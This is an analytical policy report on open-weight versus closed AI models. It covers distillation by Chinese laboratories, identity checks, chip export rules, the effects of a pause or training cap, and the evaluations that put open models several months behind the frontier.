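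Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Some Chinese models do generate text identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's answers. Such traces can show that the training data included a hosted model's text, but they don't measure how much that text improved the resulting model. Beren adds that models' reasoning is now all over the internet, so a developer could get some without opening an account.

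The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's uneven abilities. The British and American government testing institutes found K3 well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, although NIST reports that it did better than GLM-5.2. This pattern would fit a model that had learned from hosted models in areas where they answer freely, but it would fit equally well if Moonshot had done little cyber training.

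### How much of the progress distillation explains

Epoch AI has the most careful estimate, though it calls its own evidence patchy. It guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It bases this partly on Olmo 3, a fully open American model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

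Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, transfers narrow skills much more easily than broad ones. DeepSeek used its R1 model, which scored 97.3 percent on MATH, to train smaller Qwen models. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 percent on MATH, but only 33.8 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which R1 scored 71.5 percent. A benchmark in a subject covered by the distillation can therefore make the smaller model look closer to the larger one than it is.

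If distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of three to five, and efficiency grows 6× a year (Ho and colleagues' central estimate), a developer that lost distillation completely would need about seven to eleven months of ordinary progress to make up the difference. This delay would occur once and wouldn't grow each year unless distillation also became more valuable.

Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less valuable because developers now get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning. He estimates that at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the February campaigns, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

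DeepSeek's exchanges are harder to dismiss on volume. If they averaged 25,000 tokens each, they would total nearly 4 billion, about the amount Epoch AI says is enough to distil R1 into another model. But their true length is unknown, and DeepSeek seems to have wanted partly grades and rewritten answers, which teach a model less than full solutions do.

The most direct sign that distillation matters is that developers reportedly slowed down when it became harder. In November, people familiar with Z.ai told Reuters (in a report carried by The Business Times) that the company had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. The sources are anonymous and the delays had other causes too, so these accounts support Epoch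 AI's estimate that distillation has a real but limited benefit, though they don't show how large it is.

### What identity checks can do about it

The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to pass for ordinary use. An identity check makes each extra account harder to obtain. If a laboratory could recruit only 240 people with valid documents, each would have to send about 67,000 exchanges to reach the same total, which a host would notice much more easily.

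After the February discovery, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which the resellers had exploited most often. It also shares technical warning signs with other laboratories and cloud providers. The Business Times reports that by September Anthropic had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. That is twelve times the February figure. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but checks on a few kinds of account hadn't ended the practice.

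Identity checks work less well against small, well-chosen sets of requests. Lambert estimates that the datasets used at the start of post-training contain around a million prompts with good answers. Split among 240 verified people, that is about 4,200 prompts each, which a busy programmer might send. A reseller with a genuine business registration could also pass the check and sell access to people the host never sees. For these reasons, Interconnects doubts that hosts can ever fully block distillation while they sell programming access to their best models.

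Developers can also switch to distilling different models. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models after finding Anthropic's and OpenAI's harder to use. If every American host became equally strict, developers could still distil open-weight models they had downloaded. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best one to distil from, and that open models may be easier to distil.

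### Chips and rented computing power

Limits on chips affect open-weight developers mainly because so many of the leading ones are Chinese. The limits apply to Chinese companies whether or not they publish their weights, while an American company that publishes its weights can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford.

The United States has required licences for shipments of Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022, but its policy on other chips has changed repeatedly. In April 2025, according to National Law Review, the Commerce Department told Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence to export the weaker H20. H20 sales resumed in July. In December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 it attached nine conditions, including a cap tied to the number of chips shipped within the United States.

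Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. At the working rate DeepSeek achieved on its H800s, Alibaba's 75,000 chips could repeat the largest known Chinese training run, of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in nine days.

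Chinese developers could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had done this in Thailand with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, and had also acquired GB300 servers of its own. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this gap, the same rule that formally ended the January 2025 control on weights. It took effect three days later and has two main parts:

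- *Rented computing.* Operators of data centres outside the United States need a licence to supply Chinese companies with computing power above roughly the equivalent of 750 H100s. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
- *Shipments.* Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt.

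The threshold is low for training a flagship model but leaves ample room to adapt one. At DeepSeek's working rate, 750 chips would take about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, and two and a half years to repeat the largest Chinese run. A small developer could fine-tune a published model on far fewer chips. The rule requires a licence for the rental but doesn't ban it, so its effect will depend on how many licences the department grants.

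Congress may go further. According to Lau and colleagues, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in its revised form, would bar China for good from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

#### What the developers report

Open-weight developers have said little on the record about shortages. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, whom it describes as chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months, and expects the interval to stretch to a year or longer if it loses overseas access entirely. One source expected Kimi K4 to be released around the middle of 2027.

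Moonshot has tried to rent more computing capacity in Europe, although the rule also covers data centres there, and it plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The same source said that capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

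Z.ai's response to the delay shows how a developer can work around a shortage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If independent tests support the claim, users will have lost much less from the missed release date than it appears.

Distillation and chips are partly interchangeable for a developer trying to catch up. Interconnects describes hosted models as a way for companies that have money but can't get enough chips to buy extra computing power, since the host's machines produce the training data. Limiting either chips or distillation therefore makes the other more valuable. Anthropic concludes that chip controls also limit distillation, because a laboratory needs chips to train on the data it collects. Reuters' sources say both limits tightened at the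 same time in November, so nobody can yet tell how much of the delay each caused.

### If closed laboratories are capped or paused

Limits on the leading closed laboratories could slow followers even without checks on accounts or chips, because followers learn from the leaders. They hire the leaders' researchers, train on their models' answers and see from their releases what is possible. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with much less compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had done it.

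The effect depends on whether a closed laboratory restricts access or stops training. If it keeps training but withholds its best models, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, open-weight developers cannot distill those models and fall further behind. If it stops training but keeps selling access to its existing models, open-weight developers can go on distilling them until they match their performance.

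Suppose developers of closed models paused training for a year when open models were four months behind. If open models kept their usual pace until they caught up, they would match the closed models after four months. If they then advanced half as fast because they had no leading models to copy, they would end the year ahead by the equivalent of four months of normal progress. The most advanced open models would then be ahead of the closed ones, but less advanced than they would have been without the pause.

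The main disagreement is whether followers would slow down at the frontier. Beren argues that they would not slow much. DeepSeek showed with R1 that reinforcement learning can produce a reasoning model without any distilled examples, although the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. China also has plenty of experts who could write training examples, as American data companies pay people to do. Beren suspects that laboratories copy models by choice, because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people.

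Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent labs such as Moonshot most. Large companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos or the records from Xiaomi's devices. Hancock thinks Chinese progress would slow but continue if American models stopped.

Epoch AI is more sceptical about independent innovation. It credits DeepSeek with important methods, but notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most notable advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. A laboratory with ten times the compute can run many more experiments. Chinese laboratories learn from one another's published models, and would continue to do so during an American pause. The evidence suggests that followers left on their own would progress more slowly but would not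 stop. A one-year pause would probably be long enough for them to catch up.

### Do restrictions move users to open models?

The published data don't allow a comparison of open-model use before, during and after the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the suspension can't serve as a natural test. National Law Review puts the Chinese share of tokens on OpenRouter at roughly 61 percent in mid-2026, but gives no figures for the weeks before or after. Other published shares count different models or different countries, so combining them into a series would make changes in definition look like a trend.

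Even a good weekly series would be hard to interpret. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and American government evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Many developers would have tried it whether or not Fable 5 was available. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

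OpenRouter could make a better comparison from its own records by tracking customers who had used Fable 5 before the order, and similar customers who hadn't, through July. If the open-weight share of tokens rose from 30 to 45 percent among the Fable users and from 30 to 40 percent among the others, the order might explain the extra five points, while GLM-5.2, price and other factors would explain the ten-point rise in both groups. A rise that persisted after 1 July would suggest that users had lost trust in hosted models and hadn't just switched temporarily.

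The clearest case of limits pushing a user from hosted to open-weight models is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack on its systems. The company turned to GLM-5.2 only after hosted models had refused to help, so it switched because of the refusals, not the price. Verified access for defenders could prevent similar cases, but Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days, which is too slow for a company that applies after an attack has begun.

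Contract terms can push developers, as well as users, to other models. Leading American laboratories forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that used data generated by a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the early post-training of its model Inkling. It could do so legally, while the same use of GPT or Claude would have broken their terms. The ban was meant to protect American models, but it led an American company to train on a Chinese model's output. Sequoia Capital is an investor with an interest in the industry, but the example is concrete.

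For most users, the much lower price of Chinese models explains the switch better than restrictions do. The companies in the House investigation named cost among their reasons, and developers were already basing most new derivatives on Chinese models before the June order. A lower price attracts customers steadily, beginning with routine work that doesn't need the best model. A restriction should cause a sudden change among the people it affects, some of whom should switch even where the open model costs more to run or works less well. Hugging Face fits the pattern expected from a restriction, but Airbnb's customer support does not.

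Restrictions may matter more for users abroad. Anthropic's refusal to sell in China leaves customers there with domestic models, many of them open. National Law Review advises businesses elsewhere to consider that the US government can shut off an American hosted model by sending a letter. Companies that follow this advice will be hard to identify in usage data, because they may keep an open model as a backup while still using Claude every day.

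### One country's rule or a shared one

The United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to National Law Review. A rule that both countries enforced would therefore reach most developers able to train a leading model, open or closed, but a rule enforced only by the United States would have quite different effects.

| Effect | American rule alone | Rule shared with China |
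|---|---|---|
| Distillation becomes harder | Partly: followers use resellers, less strict hosts or open models | More so if China penalises its own laboratories; open models can still serve as teachers |
| Chips become scarcer | Yes, at home and abroad, but not for chips made in China | Yes, if both countries inspect each other's data centres |
| Followers have less to copy | For a while; then Chinese laboratories copy one another | Yes, for as long as both comply |
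| Open developers catch up during a pause | Yes, outside the United States | Only up to the shared limit |
| Users move to open models | To old and new Chinese models | To models already published or still permitted |

Of these limits, chip controls lose the least effectiveness when the United States acts alone. Tom's Hardware notes that the existing controls cover advanced AI chips made anywhere in the world, because the chips depend on American technology. Restricting access to hosted models gives the government much less influence abroad, since a foreign customer can replace a hosted American model with a downloaded Chinese one in an afternoon.

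A pause or training cap would lose the most effectiveness. If it applied only to American laboratories, it would hold back the leaders and let their followers pass them, unless chip controls also held the followers back. Amodei's proposals would avoid some of this problem, because chip controls and action against distillation both restrict the followers.

A shared cap could still affect the two countries unequally, depending on its level. Under a joint cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, Chinese developers could scale up fivefold before reaching the limit, while the largest American laboratories would have to stop at once. For the first year or two, it would work much like a cap on American laboratories alone. A lower cap would bind both sides, but it would require China to restrain the laboratories that would gain most from a US-only rule.

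Neither arrangement would cover developers in other countries. France's Mistral is the only one that observers consistently describe as near the frontier, and it publishes weights. It would have access to little of the world's compute, but it could use every open model that American and Chinese developers had already released.

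## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

The example of a one-year pause assumed that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months. For open models released in the first half of 2026, evaluators have published figures ranging from about three to about eight months. These figures can all be right, because the evaluators tested different abilities and counted the months differently.

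### Lag and score gap

Imagine a chart with release dates along the bottom and test scores up the side. One line follows the best closed model, and a lower line follows the best open-weight model. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, in months. The score gap is the vertical distance, in points. The slope of the closed line converts one into the other:

score gap ≈ lag in years × points gained per year

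The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag is about 5 points, and an 8-point gap is a little over six months.

Converting a score gap into a time lag assumes that scores rise steadily, but they rise in jumps. When a laboratory releases a much better closed model, the score gap widens immediately, while the lag grows gradually until an open-weight model catches up.

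### How the Epoch index works

The index combines more than 45 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* notes. Hardly any model has taken all of them, so a plain average would reward models that happened to take the easy ones. Epoch AI instead uses the approach of Ho, Denain and colleagues, whose benchmark scale also produced the estimate of 6× a year for efficiency gains. A statistical fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time:

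expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope is how sharply a particular benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both. GPT-5 scores 150 on the scale, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

A single score is quite uncertain. Epoch AI's table gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which were released more than eight months apart. So small differences in rank mean very little. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but Epoch AI's table puts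 it 0.2 points below an Alibaba model from July of that year.

Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. In October 2025 it compared a gap of around 7 points to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in the later table. Scores from different editions therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Epoch's four months

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI published the four-month estimate in May 2026. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, they found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The estimate is the average number of days between the two dates.

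To decide whether one model is "significantly better" than another, they drew many random samples from the full set of benchmark scores and refitted the index to each one. Suppose an open model scores below Google's Gemini 3 Pro overall but above it in 80 of 1,000 samples. That is 8 percent, above the 5 percent threshold, so the open model counts as having plausibly caught up. Comparing both models within the same sample is fairer than checking whether their intervals overlap, because a sample that happens to include many hard tests affects both models.

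The average score gap over the same period was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval: 7 to 11), more than the 5 points expected from a four-month lag. The 5 percent rule explains most of the difference, because it favors open models when measuring lag but not when measuring the score gap. When Edwards and Emberson required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months, equivalent to 7.5 points.

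The size of the gap depends on this choice, as Kimi K2.6 shows. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scores above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind closed models at release. It could also be described as about as good as GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier.

### Government tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai models

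CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. It tested the model in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical method is similar to Epoch AI's but simpler, and works with individual questions. A model's chance of solving a question depends only on the model's capability minus the question's difficulty.

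CAISI reports the results on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggest a smaller gap. CAISI reads them as putting the model level with closed models about two months old. DeepSeek itself wrote that the model trailed the frontier by approximately three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's own estimate is the most trustworthy of the three for general ability because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

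Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released two months later on 16 June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber. But the assessment lists no abstract-reasoning test, and abstract reasoning was one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest fields, where it scored 46 percent against GPT-5.5's 79. Some of the apparent improvement from eight months to six may come from leaving out that test.

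CAISI also compares American models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open-weight ones. The two gaps are the same only while the best Chinese model is open-weight, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

#### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber ability only. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

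AISI also tested the models on simulated attacks against computer networks. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when new, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on this task was longer than the headline range. AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of cyber skill.

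### The Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3

The shortest of these lags comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looks up the earliest date on which a closed model had reached each open model's score. GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. It looks much further behind when compared by score with the leading closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which had 60 points.

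This index changes too. AI Tech Connect's *Open-Weight Models Closed the Gap* lists a spring score of 54 for Kimi K2.6, apparently from an earlier version of the index. Comparing that with GLM-5.2's 51 in June would wrongly suggest that the best open model had become worse.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, divided opinion more than any earlier open model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had been out for five weeks by then, so K3 was at least five weeks behind. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

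Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* reports that Moonshot also said another model may have answered some of the questions put to Fable 5, and that safety filters may have held back GPT-5.6 Sol. Either would make K3 look better by comparison.

The government institutes found a much larger gap on cyber tasks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, which tests models on turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The Decoder gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

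| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models managed six or seven. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, and CAISI had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4 percent on the same benchmark earlier in July. Small differences in the table therefore aren't very meaningful, but the gap to the American models is far too large for that to explain.

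K3's general ability may only continue the usual pace of improvement among Chinese models. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi notes that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing trend for those models.

The published lags compare as follows. The months for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's row come from the release dates.

| Evaluator and date | Abilities tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
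|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best on each day since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best on each day since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by strict score |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General, partly on private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, partly on private tests | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months; about 4 on cyber |
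| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most three percentage points below GPT-5.5, but both got nearly everything right, so the competitions were too easy to show how far apart the models are. On PortBench, CAISI's test of rewriting a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Open models also seem weak at some visual tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a benchmark of photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

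PortBench is also private, so developers can't train a model to do well on it. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true lag would be close to CAISI's eight. Epoch AI also thinks public benchmarks understate the gap, and suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

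Private tests can also be unfair to open models because an evaluator that wants to keep its questions secret may avoid the developer's own service and use another host, which may run the model badly. *How far behind are open models* warns that this could exaggerate the gap. CAISI avoided the problem by running the weights on servers it rented and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. It still found the same weakness on private tests, so bad hosting can't be the whole explanation.

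#### Tools, effort and price

Evaluators decide how long a model may work, which tools it has and how they phrase the task. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

The institutes also switched off the closed models' outer safety filters for the capability tests. This is the right choice for finding out what the models can do, but ordinary customers can't get that performance. For a customer whose requests the filters block, the gap on cyber work is smaller in practice than in the tests, and open-weight models may even be ahead.

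Most tests limit how much text a model may process, not how much the run may cost. According to AISI, one full-length network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could therefore run DeepSeek's model 71 times. The extra attempts would help with tasks the model solves occasionally, but not with a step it can never complete.

#### Closed models held back

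The closed frontier in these comparisons is usually the best closed model with enough public test results. Laboratories hold some models back for safety or commercial reasons, so the real frontier may be further ahead. CAISI tested one such model, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, alongside GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview was barely better than GPT-5.5 on PortBench, but on ExploitBench it scored 57 percent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Leaving out restricted models therefore matters most for cyber, where laboratories also have the strongest reason to restrict them.

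### The record since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, finds that no open model matched GPT-4 until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year later. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones.

That estimate soon looked too long. OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open one, four months later. Open models had still not caught up by the spring of 2025, around when a straight line from a gap of over twelve months in July to four in January would have reached zero. R1 itself had not fully caught up, and OpenAI released o3 in April.

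The gap has been irregular since then, as scores from a single edition of Epoch AI's table show. Each row compares an open-weight model with a strong closed model that had already been released.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Closed model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.2 | o3 | 147.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 145.8 | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 1.6 |
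| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 6.1 |

On 25 July 2025, Alibaba's new Qwen3 was less than two points behind Grok 4. GPT-5 came out thirteen days later and widened the gap to more than four points. The gap is always shortest on the day of an open release, which is when people write about it and when CAISI, AISI and yaroslavvb measure it. Epoch AI's average also includes the weeks between open releases. The government institutes would report longer lags if they averaged in the same way.

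Epoch AI's estimate of the lag fell from about a year to three months partly because its method changed. The three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the period for which Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of a year. The statistical test may explain some of the difference. The original GPT-4 has an interval of 121.5 to 134 on the index, so under the 5 percent rule a considerably weaker open model could count as plausibly matching it. The later rise from three months to four is less suspect, but it is small and compares a five-month period with one of almost three years.

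Sources also differ on whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that open models released from January to September 2025 lagged by six to ten months on cyber tasks, and that the lag had since shrunk to between four and seven months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data, describes a gap that had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. CFR, however, thinks the American lead over China may be widening. AISI warns against projecting its cyber result forward, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and open models had not yet had time to match them.

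If a single company's later assessment is right, the Z.ai model in the House committees' example, apparently GLM-5.3, matched Mythos Preview after about four months. But K3 had been far behind in July.

### Choosing a figure for a policy question

Organisations that need to fix their software before attackers get better tools should plan around the lag for cyber abilities and use the short end of AISI's range, because being ready three months early would do them little harm compared with being three months late. They should count from when a closed laboratory first has the ability, even if it restricts access to the model. On that basis, an ability that Anthropic showed in April could have been available in a downloadable model by August.

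For a compute cap or a pause, a broad index is more suitable, ideally one corrected for public benchmarks. In the earlier example, open models started four months behind and were four months ahead by the end of a one-year pause by closed developers. If they start eight months behind, as CAISI's figure suggests, they spend eight months catching up and finish only two months ahead. If the pause began in January, a government that relied on the four-month lag would expect to lose its lead by May, but it would have until September.

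CAISI's comparison measures the American lead over China, not the gap between open and closed models. It can't show how American open models are doing, and it would stop measuring open models at all if the leading Chinese laboratories kept their weights private.

A company deciding whether to replace a hosted model needs to know the price and the score gap on its own tasks. An average of 45 benchmarks is little help to a firm that only wants to summarise support calls. A regulator cannot tell from any of these lags whether publishing a particular model would add to the danger, because a model eight months behind the closed frontier may still be the most dangerous one available without safeguards. The regulator has to compare the new model with the best one people can already download, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

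## How could published trends show that open-weight models have stalled?

Open-weight models have stalled if the best open-weight score stops rising, or rises much more slowly, and this continues. Two other changes can easily look like a stall. Open-weight models can keep improving but fall further behind closed models that improve faster. Developers can also stop publishing weights while still improving the models they keep private.

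Each change shows up in different data:

- *A stall* shows in the highest score that any open-weight model had reached by each date. Finding it takes scores on a single scale, release dates, and a record of which models have public weights.
- *A growing lag* shows only when the same record exists for closed models.
- *An end to publication* shows in developers' release records: which models they announced, whether and when they published the weights, and under what licence.

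Open-weight models can stop setting records while developers continue to publish them, as happened in early 2026. No open-weight model beat Kimi K2.5 on Epoch AI's index from 27 January to 7 April, though Z.ai published GLM-5 and Google published Gemma 4 during those ten weeks. At the end of March, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which was available only as a hosted model, scored about a point above Kimi K2.5. That difference is within the margin of error, but a large and lasting one of this kind would mean that developers were withholding the weights of their best models.

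Release records already show some signs of a stall. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model. Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's, and has not published Behemoth's. An average delay leaves out models like Behemoth, so it can stay short even as more models go unpublished. Those models should therefore be counted separately.

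Licences are also getting stricter. @IT reports that Moonshot AI set tighter terms for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest Qwen 3.8 Max model. These terms matter to businesses, but they don't mean that publication has ended, because anyone can still download the files.

### How long a stall takes to show

If open-weight models stop improving while the best closed-model score keeps rising by 15 points a year, the score gap grows by 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25 points a month, and the lag grows by one month every month.

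Because benchmarks measure each model imprecisely, some growth in the gap could be noise. Assume, for illustration, a standard error (the typical size of a measurement error) of 2 points on each score. While the best open model stays the same, growth in the gap is simply the difference between two closed scores, one from the start of the period and one from the end. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is:

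√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

By convention, a change of twice the standard error, here about 5.7 points, is too large to dismiss as noise. At 1.25 points a month, the gap grows that much in about 4.5 months. A test at that point would detect the change only about half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the measured growth too small as too large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the gap has to grow by about 8 points, which takes 6.4 months.

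The real errors are a little smaller. Epoch AI's published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 1 point for Kimi K2.6, 1.5 for Kimi K3 and almost 2 for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI also measured a trend of 14 points a year for the best models overall. Using that trend and an error of 1.9 points raises the estimate from 4.5 months to 4.6.

The open model's score cancels out of this calculation, so a growing gap proves only that closed models have advanced. Evidence that open models have stopped improving has to come from no open model setting a new record score.

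#### How long a silence means something

If new records arrive at random, on average once every *m* months, the chance of waiting at least *t* months for the next one is:

P = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If records come every three months on average, six months will pass without a new one 13.5 percent of the time by chance, and nine months 5 percent of the time.

Open-weight models have set records more often than that. In Epoch AI's scores, ten models broke the open-weight record between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, or one every 54 days. Some broke it by a few tenths of a point, which means little when the scores have errors this large. Counting only models that beat the last counted record by at least a point leaves seven, or one every 77 days.

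| Average time between records | Chance of a 6-month silence | Chance of a 9-month silence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (illustrative) | 13.5% | 5% |
| 77 days (records by at least a point) | 9% | 3% |
| 54 days (all records) | 3% | 0.6% |

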